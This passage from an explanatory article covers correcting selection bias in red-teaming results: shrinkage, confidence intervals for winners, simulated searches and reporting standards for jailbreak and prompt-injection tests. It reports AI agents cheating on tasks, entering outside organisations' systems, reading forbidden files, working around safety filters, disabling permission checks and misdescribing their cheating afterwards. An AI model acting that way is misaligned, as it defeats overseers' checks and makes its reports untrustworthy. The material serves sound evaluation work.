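Suppose the pool mean is 20%, the true rates have a spread of 10 points, and the noise is 4 points. The fraction is 100/(100 + 16) = 0.86. A prompt with an observed score of 60% is 40 points above the mean, so its corrected score is 20 + 0.86 × 40, or about 54.5%.

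S must be estimated from the log. The variance of the observed scores is roughly the true variance, S², plus the noise variance, E². If the observed scores have a standard deviation of 10.8 points and E is 4 points, S² is about 10.8² − 4², or 100. If the scores are correlated, E should include only the noise that the configurations don't share.

The correction is larger when the prompts' true rates differ less. If the true spread is only 4 points, the fraction is one half. In the earlier example with this spread, the best of 200 prompts scored 35.5% on average, and shrinkage lowers that to about 28%, which was its average true rate. If the true rates don't differ at all, every corrected score is the pool mean.

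The formula doesn't contain the number of configurations, so if the assumed distribution of true rates is right, a prompt that scored 60% has the same expected true rate whether it was the best of 200 or the only one anyone looked at. But the answer depends heavily on that distribution. In the example, 60% is 3.7 standard deviations above the mean, and under the assumed distribution the chance that any of 200 prompts would score so high is about 2%. So the winner may belong to a different kind of attack that works much better than the rest, in which case shrinkage would lower its score too far.

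Shrinkage can also correct too little. In Xu and colleagues' simulations, a standard form of it removed only 22% of the winner's bias. They had fitted one distribution to all 173 entries, which ranged from very weak to very strong. That range probably made nearly all the variation look real, even though the leaders were so close that chance often determined which one ranked first.

Hu and Tang tried shrinkage on their self-rewriting instructions. With 16 items, the best candidate's measured lead over the average of its generation was about 5 points too large. Shrinkage brought the average lead to within 0.6 points of the held-out figure. Over 151 complete runs, it also removed most of the average overstatement, but the errors in the corrected gains still ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points in individual settings. Shrinkage compares candidates with one another, so it can't detect an error that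 they all share. In a genetic search, the members of a late generation may all have inherited luck from the same ancestor, which would make the pool mean too high as well.

### Confidence intervals for a winner

*Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2019) develops estimates and confidence intervals that account for the selection. Its examples include the policy that did best in a randomised trial and the investment strategy with the best past results.

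One of their methods uses the distribution of the winner's score across only those repetitions of the contest that it wins. If the scores are independent and roughly normal, this distribution is a bell curve with everything below the runner-up's score cut off. *Inference after selection on randomized p-values* (2026) describes how to turn this curve into an interval. The 95% interval contains every possible true rate for which the observed score would fall in the middle 95% of the cut-off curve. The estimate is the rate for which the observed score would be the curve's median.

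The table applies this to a winner with a score of 31% and a standard error of 4 points. The usual interval would be 23% to 39%.

| Runner-up's score | Corrected estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 31% | 23% to 39% |
| 28% | 29% | 11% to 39% |
| 30% | 21% | 0% to 37% |

The correction changes almost nothing when the winning prompt has a clear lead, but the interval is nearly useless when the top scores are close, because a weak prompt that won by chance would also tend to win narrowly. *Valuing Winners* notes that these intervals can become infinitely long in such cases.

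A simpler method avoids this by making the intervals wide enough to cover all the configurations at once. For 200 prompts, each interval extends 3.66 standard errors on either side of the score, instead of the usual 1.96. There is then at least a 95% chance that every interval contains its prompt's true score, including the interval for whichever prompt wins. The winner's interval becomes 16% to 46%. The method remains valid if the scores are correlated, but the interval is just as wide when the winner is far ahead.

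Andrews and colleagues combine the two in a hybrid interval, which follows the cut-off curve but can't extend beyond a slightly widened simultaneous interval. In the near tie, its lower limit would be close to 16% instead of 0%. *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) points out that this changes the guarantee. The original interval is right in 95% of the repetitions in which a particular prompt wins, while the hybrid is right in 95% of all repetitions, whichever prompt wins. The hybrid's guarantee is enough for most reports of a strongest result. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) adds that the hybrid never quite returns to the usual interval, even when the winner is clearly ahead, because it reserves part of the permitted error for the simultaneous interval.

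All of these intervals assume a single selection among configurations fixed in advance. In a genetic search, the winning prompt exists only because the prompts it was derived from were selected earlier on the same requests, and a valid interval would have to account for all of those selections. The simultaneous interval doesn't do this, because counting the 200 prompts in the log leaves out the many others that the search would have generated if earlier results had been different.

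### Simulating a search with no real differences

A tester can also simulate the search with every configuration given the same true rate, so that any lead the winner gains is due to luck. The tester keeps the real search's budget, population size and selection rules, replaces each verdict with a random draw at that rate, and records the winning score. Repeating this a thousand times shows the range of scores that luck alone can produce.

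If the list of prompts was fixed and the full table of results exists, shuffling the results is better than inventing verdicts. The tester separately shuffles each request's results among the prompts, then finds the highest total score. Each request keeps the same number of successful prompts, so hard requests remain hard, but any differences between the prompts' total scores are now due to chance. Boulesteix and Strobl shuffled class labels for the same purpose.

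The best shuffled score depends on how much the requests vary in difficulty. With 200 prompts, 100 requests and an average success rate of 20%, it will average about 31% if all the requests are equally hard. If half the requests never succeed and the other half succeed 40% of the time, it will average about 29.5%. The best-of-K formula gives similar answers if the tester knows the correlation between prompts' scores, but shuffling takes the part due to request difficulty directly from the table. Shuffling loses any extra similarity between related prompts, which usually makes the best shuffled score slightly too high.

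If the real winner scored 60%, luck alone is not a plausible explanation, because the simulated winner would almost never reach 40%. The simulation doesn't give the winner's true rate, but subtracting the simulated bias of 11 points from 60% gives 49%. This is a cautious estimate for a fixed list of prompts, because the bias is largest when all the prompts have the same true rate.

#### When prompts inherit luck

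For a genetic search, the tester also has to decide how closely a child's results follow its parent's, and the corrected score can depend almost entirely on that choice. Suppose a program keeps one prompt at a time and starts with one that succeeds on 20 of 100 requests. Each mutation replaces the results on ten randomly chosen requests and leaves the other 90 unchanged. Each new result has a 20% chance of being a success, so every prompt the program writes has a true success rate of 20% on new requests. The program keeps a mutation if the total score rises.

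After 200 mutations, the search score will be about 50%. The best of 200 unrelated prompts would score only 31%, because each one starts over on all 100 requests. Mutations change the results on a few requests at a time, so the search can keep earlier lucky results while adding new ones.

The other corrections would miss most of this bias. The bootstrap, for example, would choose one of the later prompts on about 63 of the requests and score it on the other 37. That score would still be well over 40%, because the program used all 100 requests to build the prompt. Real mutations are probably less simple, and many will also change the true rate. But unless a tester has measured how much prompts inherit, a simulated genetic search gives only a range of possible biases, in this example from 11 to about 30 points.

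### Which correction to use

| What the tester has | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|
| A fixed list and the full table of results | RULER or the bootstrap for a single figure, and the hybrid interval for its uncertainty |
| A fixed list and only the total scores | Shrinkage, if the scores roughly follow a bell curve |
| A fixed list, but only its length and the winner's score | The equal-rate simulation, as an upper limit on the average bias |
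| A genetic search, with or without a full log | New items |

RULER adjusts the top score in the existing ranking, while the bootstrap estimates how well winners chosen this way tend to do on other items. With a fixed list and a few hundred items, the two results should usually be close, so a large difference is a reason to distrust both.

Correcting a score from a genetic search requires new items because the search influenced every result in the log. Nested cross-validation can't replace them because it evaluates the search method, not the prompt already found. New items are also necessary after any search in which a person used the results to write the next prompt.

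A small number of new items can remove the bias. Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and the current one on 64 items that the loop had never used for selection. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number the loop had used to score candidates with 16 items. It removed the average bias in the reported gain. The root-mean-square error, which had been 15.5 points, fell to 5.7, but a typical gain was only about that size. Hu and Tang estimate that measuring gains of a few points would take a few hundred items.

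Scores can also rise on retesting, which no correction for luck would predict. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) describes an evolutionary search and a random search for reward functions, the formulas that rate an AI agent's performance during training. Both searches scored each candidate with three random seeds per task, and the three finalists from each were then retested with ten fresh seeds per task. All three evolutionary finalists scored lower than before. The highest search score had been 0.707, and the best finalist's new score was 0.596. All three random-search finalists scored higher, and the best of them rose from 0.610 to 0.632. A winner's curse could explain the fall but not the rise, and the paper suggests that the new seeds may have differed in difficulty. A correction would have lowered the scores from both searches and kept the evolutionary winner ahead, but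 the random-search winner did better on the fresh seeds.

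## Writing the report and checking someone else's

Nobody can judge how much of the strongest result is due to luck without knowing about the search that produced it. A tester can describe the search without revealing the attack prompt, and should describe it even if no data was left for a held-out test.

### What the report should state

A report of a strongest result should give:

1. The claim (that a failure exists, that one prompt or one search succeeds at a given rate, or that no attack does better) and the rule for counting attempts.
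2. The exact version of the model, its decoding settings and the safeguards that were active.
3. The number of configurations scored and the number of complete searches, including pilots and abandoned runs.
4. The items and the judge that guided the search.
5. The stopping rule, and whether the team fixed it before starting.
6. The winner's search score, as a count as well as a percentage.
7. The held-out score with its 95% interval, the number of items, and any groups of related items. If there is no held-out score, the report should say so and name the correction used instead.
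8. The repeat rate, which is the share of the winning prompt's recorded successes that happen again when the tester sends the same prompt and request a second time.
9. The number of verdicts that a person checked, and how many of them were wrong.

Existing guidance covers part of this list. *STREAM* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, was developed with advice from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies, and includes a three-page template for developers. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* adds that readers need to see what the model was compared with and the rule used to convert the result into a risk level.

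Testers can easily understate the number of configurations, K. Suppose a team scores 1,200 prompts in pilot searches and 200 in its final search, all on the same 100 requests, and would have reported the best prompt from any search. K is 1,400, not 200. If every prompt has a true rate of 20%, the winner's expected score is about 33%, compared with 31% if K were 200.

For a prompt made for a single request, the main result is how often the prompt succeeds when repeated, and one repeat isn't enough to estimate that. A tester who sends the prompt 20 more times and gets 7 successes can report a rate of 35%, with a 95% interval of roughly 15% to 59%.

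### A model paragraph

All the numbers in this example are invented.

> The team searched for one prompt that would make Model X, version 2.1, comply with many different harmful requests while its safeguards were active. Each request got one attempt. A genetic search scored 1,200 prompts on 150 requests, using judge A, and stopped after 30 generations, as planned. The team ran no other search on these requests. The winning prompt succeeded on 87 of the 150 (58%). On 200 new requests of the same kinds, two people counted 82 successes, so the team estimates the prompt's success rate at 41% (95% interval 34% to 48%). Without the prompt, 6 of the 200 requests succeeded (3%). Much of the gap between 58% and 41% comes from lucky responses during the search. When the team sent the prompt with the original 150 requests again, judge A counted only 72 successes (48%). Only 63 of the 87 original successes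 (72%) happened again. On the new requests, judge A counted 85 successes (42.5%), so lenient judging explains little of the gap. The remaining difference, between 48% and 42.5%, may be because the prompt suited the original requests, or it may be chance.

Repeating the test on the original requests helps explain the gap because it changes only the responses. Using new requests then changes the items, and using human verdicts changes the judge. These three steps lower the score by 10, 5.5 and 1.5 points, for a total of 17.

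The repeat results also show a direct sign of selection. Twenty-four requests went from success to failure, while nine went from failure to success. If the first scores hadn't influenced the choice of prompt, the two tries would be interchangeable, so both kinds of change would be about equally common. A split at least this uneven in the same direction would then occur less than 1% of the time.

A title or summary with room for only one rate should give the 41%. The 58% belongs in the full report, where readers can see how the search produced it.

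### Checking a published result

In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) suggests asking what any safety evaluation measured and which claims that supports. When the result is the strongest one from a search, five warning signs help to answer these questions.

| Sign | What it suggests | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| The report gives only a maximum | Luck may explain much of the winner's lead | The scores of all the configurations, and a held-out score for the winner |
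| The number of tries is missing | The rate may depend on a very large budget | Attempts per request, and the number of configurations scored |
| One judge guided the search and graded the result | Some successes may be errors by the judge | Verdicts from a second judge or a person, on both successes and failures |
| The item set is small | The bias and the margin of error may both be large | Results for each item, and a test on more items |
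| The methods had unequal budgets | The winner may simply have had more attempts | Success rates for both methods at the same number of attempts |

#### Maximums and missing counts

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports both a maximum and an average, and they give very different impressions of how much cheating inflated the results. The study ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited every run for cheating, such as searching the web for a published solution. Under the standard instructions, cheating inflated some models' pass rates by as much as five times. But the average pass rate was 41.5% with cheating and 26.1% without it, so cheating inflated the average by about 1.6 times. With 23 tasks per model, a model that passed five tasks and cheated on four of them would produce the fivefold figure.

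Even if a report omits the number of prompts, a reader who knows the number of items can roughly check whether luck could explain the winning score. The reader subtracts an ordinary prompt's score from the winner's and divides by the standard error. If the prompts are equally good and independent, the best of about 500 leads by three standard errors on average, and a lead of five would take more than a million prompts. If an ordinary prompt scores 20% on 100 items, those leads correspond to scores of 32% and 40%.

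The check fails for genetic searches, where prompts can inherit luck from their parent prompts, so readers need to know what kind of search was used before they can rule out luck.

The number of attempts per request can matter even more than the number of prompts. VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (a system card is a developer's report on the tests it ran on a model). The tests used prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the rate was 57.1% by the 200th attempt. A report that gave only the 17.8% figure would describe the model very differently from one that gave only the 78.6% figure.

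The rise is also much slower than it would be if every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success. Readers can't work out one rate from the other, so they need a curve of success rate against the number of attempts.

#### Judges and small item sets

An automatic check may not measure the result a reader cares about. Kouremetis audited a benchmark that counted a task as passed if the model submitted the right answer, and found that 37.1% of passes under the standard instructions involved cheating. Earlier audits that Kouremetis cites found much less cheating, including one that found it in 3.4% of successful runs on a set of models. Readers therefore need to know how many results were checked and what the checker looked for, not just that someone checked them.

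Even a modest sample can be useful. If a person reads 50 randomly chosen successes and confirms all of them, the 95% upper limit on the share of false successes is about 6%. The person should also read some of the failures.

The security company Gray Swan keeps a public record of its tests, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. One of its benchmarks, for example, uses a small item set: it measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, and its score is the average over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan runs each variant of a scenario five times. The repeats reduce the effect of luck in the agent's behaviour but don't make up for having only 25 scenarios.

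The lowest rate was 0.8%, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. An agent would get this score by cheating in 20% of runs on one scenario and never on the other 24, so replacing that one scenario could change the score completely. The related model GPT-6.2 Sol scored 1.1%, too small a difference to show which of the two cheats less. By contrast, the highest rate, 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, would have a standard error of only about 10 points even if that model always cheated on some scenarios and never on the rest.

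Kouremetis's results for individual models have the same limitation. The study's 1,518 runs amount to one for each combination of model, task and instructions. Stricter instructions seemed to increase cheating in four models, but with 23 runs per model under each set of instructions, a few such reversals could happen by chance. The overall fall in cheating, from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest instructions, is based on far more runs.

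#### Unequal budgets

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* announced that it had built an automated red-teaming system. Anthropic had compared the system with its bug bounties, which paid outsiders to find ways past its biological-weapons filters from April 20 to September 11. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026) reports that the system did better in 23 of 24 comparisons within 48 hours.

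Luck is unlikely to explain 23 wins out of 24 if the comparisons were independent. But the durations, 48 hours and nearly five months, don't measure the search budgets, because a program can send far more prompts per hour than a person. To compare the skill of the two approaches, a reader would need to know how many prompts each sent to the filters and their success rates at equal numbers of prompts.

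Anthropic's stated goal was instead a system whose findings matched or exceeded those of all the bounty participants combined. Unequal budgets are acceptable for that claim, since a company deciding how to test its own filters can use whatever budget it has. They would be a problem only if someone cited the 23 wins as proof that the program is better per attempt.

Budgets can also differ when a developer takes its competitors' scores from published sources. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 says that Anthropic generally does this for other companies' models, though it ran some of the tests itself. A reader comparing two such scores should check that the developers allowed the same number of attempts and put similar effort into prompts and scaffolds.

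### The costs of the two errors

Reporting an uncorrected maximum can exaggerate both how dangerous a model is and how well an attack works. A developer might spend months defending against an attack that had one lucky run, or tighten a filter so much that it blocks students and doctors. Other researchers may use the inflated rate as a baseline for their own methods.

Selection bias can also create a false improvement. In the invented example, the winning prompt scored 58% in the search but had a held-out rate of 41%. If the developer tests the next version with the same prompt on new requests and gets 41%, that version seems 17 points safer, even if the model hasn't changed. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of evaluations. Such a comparison is fair only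 if both scores are held-out and come from the same items, or if the tester ran an equal search against each model.

The opposite error is to use a lower, corrected score to call a model safe when its failure was real. Suppose a search gets a model to give instructions for something dangerous on one of 150 requests, and an expert confirms that they would work. The prompt that worked then fails on all 200 new requests. A developer might write that the attack "did not replicate", and a reader could take this to mean that the model is safe.

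But the held-out test measured how well one prompt works on other requests. It didn't test whether the original answer was harmful, which the expert had already settled. An attacker can also run a new search for each request instead of reusing this prompt.

Failing to repeat the original success wouldn't show that the model is safe either. If the prompt has a 5% chance of working on its request, there is a 36% chance that 20 further tries will all be unsuccessful. Shrinkage can also make the model look safe, because it may lower a prompt's estimated success rate almost to zero if most prompts in the pool never worked. That estimate may well be right, but a prompt that rarely works still shows that the model can fail.

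A tester should therefore report a confirmed failure whatever its held-out rate. A harmful answer is still harmful if it took many prompts to find, and the developer needs to know about the failure to fix it. Whether a low rate is acceptable depends on the harm. A 0.1% chance of a rude reply may be acceptable, but the same chance of usable weapon instructions probably isn't, since an attacker can try a thousand times. Leaving out low-rate failures would also be a form of selection, because readers would see only the failures that were easy to reproduce.

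Some failures matter mainly because they happened. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* described three cases in which a Claude model, working in or with a test environment, got into the real systems of outside organisations. The share of test runs that ended this way would help predict future incidents, but it wouldn't change what happened to those three organisations.

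The report should present the two findings together. For the dangerous instructions, it could state that the model gave a working answer to one request, which an expert confirmed, and that the same prompt succeeded on none of 200 new requests. The first finding supports fixing the model, and the second is evidence that this prompt doesn't work widely.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix findings before publication. This delay can protect users, but the report should still include the original failure and the version of the model that had it. If the developer retests only the prompt that caused the failure, a clean result shows that the fix works on that prompt. Because the developer designed the fix with that prompt in view, estimating how safe the new version is requires a new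 search.

### Reporting in the second half of 2026

The UK AI Security Institute reported both an existence result and rates when it tested five models for cheating in July 2026. Cheating meant reaching a goal through actions that were banned or outside the task, such as attacking the test system. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports 475 runs per model. The rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

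Each rate is an average over all of a model's runs, not the highest rate found in a search for prompts that encourage cheating. Selection bias arises only when someone singles out the worst model. The five reported rates average 11%. If that were every model's true rate, the highest of five independent scores would average about 12.7%. The reported rates vary more than chance would usually produce, so the models probably do differ. But the margins of error are 2 to 3 percentage points, and would be larger if a few tasks accounted for most of the cheating, so the order of the three OpenAI models, at 11.4%, 12.6% and 14.1%, is uncertain.

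The institute also asked the models afterwards whether they had cheated, and the models called their behaviour wrong less than half the time. Asking the tested model is therefore a poor substitute for checking the results independently.

Gray Swan avoids one kind of selection by publishing every result from its benchmarks. It keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them, and it runs each new release on the benchmarks. Its rates for chemical and biological misuse measure how often a single attempt succeeds. The chemical rate for Gemini 4 Neon was 5.7%, but readers can't work out the rate at 50 attempts per request from that figure alone.

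Gray Swan collects attacks for its tests through public competitions. An attack chosen because it broke one model may look stronger against that model than it is. Testing the attack on a model released later provides fresh data, but the new model is a different target, and its developer may have trained it to resist the attack.

The figures from its competition of November 16 to 27 show why a count of attempts needs some interpretation. Participants made 5.7 million attempts, counting each message as one, and 157,308 of them (2.8%) succeeded. The success rate was lowest against GPT-6.1 Terra, at 0.3%, but if the attempts were spread evenly over the models, that would still be more than 600 successes.

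Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants broke any model, and they averaged 133 successes each. Many of those successes probably came from reusing a method that had already worked. The 157,308 successes therefore represent fewer separate weaknesses, and the number of independent trials was far below 5.7 million.

Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, identifies which version each section tested. Unless otherwise stated, the results come from the final version, which matters because a search against an earlier version could have found a prompt that no longer works. The card also reports failures found by monitoring the company's own use. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses (under 100 per million), the model worked around safety filters or started other agents with permission checks turned off.

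An outside tester also saw Mythos 5.1 use a flaw in its test environment to read files it wasn't supposed to reach. Anthropic rated the incident low severity but reported it "for transparency". That is the right way to treat a confirmed failure, because readers can disagree with the rating only if they know about the incident.

The card's statement that Anthropic has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1 is instead a clean result, like those discussed earlier. How strong this evidence is depends on how often the same search would find such a jailbreak in a model known to have one.

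For another result, the card gives both the worrying score and Anthropic's reasons for discounting it, so readers can judge the reasoning. On a test of running online influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range Anthropic associates with a higher level of risk. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to distinguish between strong models and used simulated people as targets.
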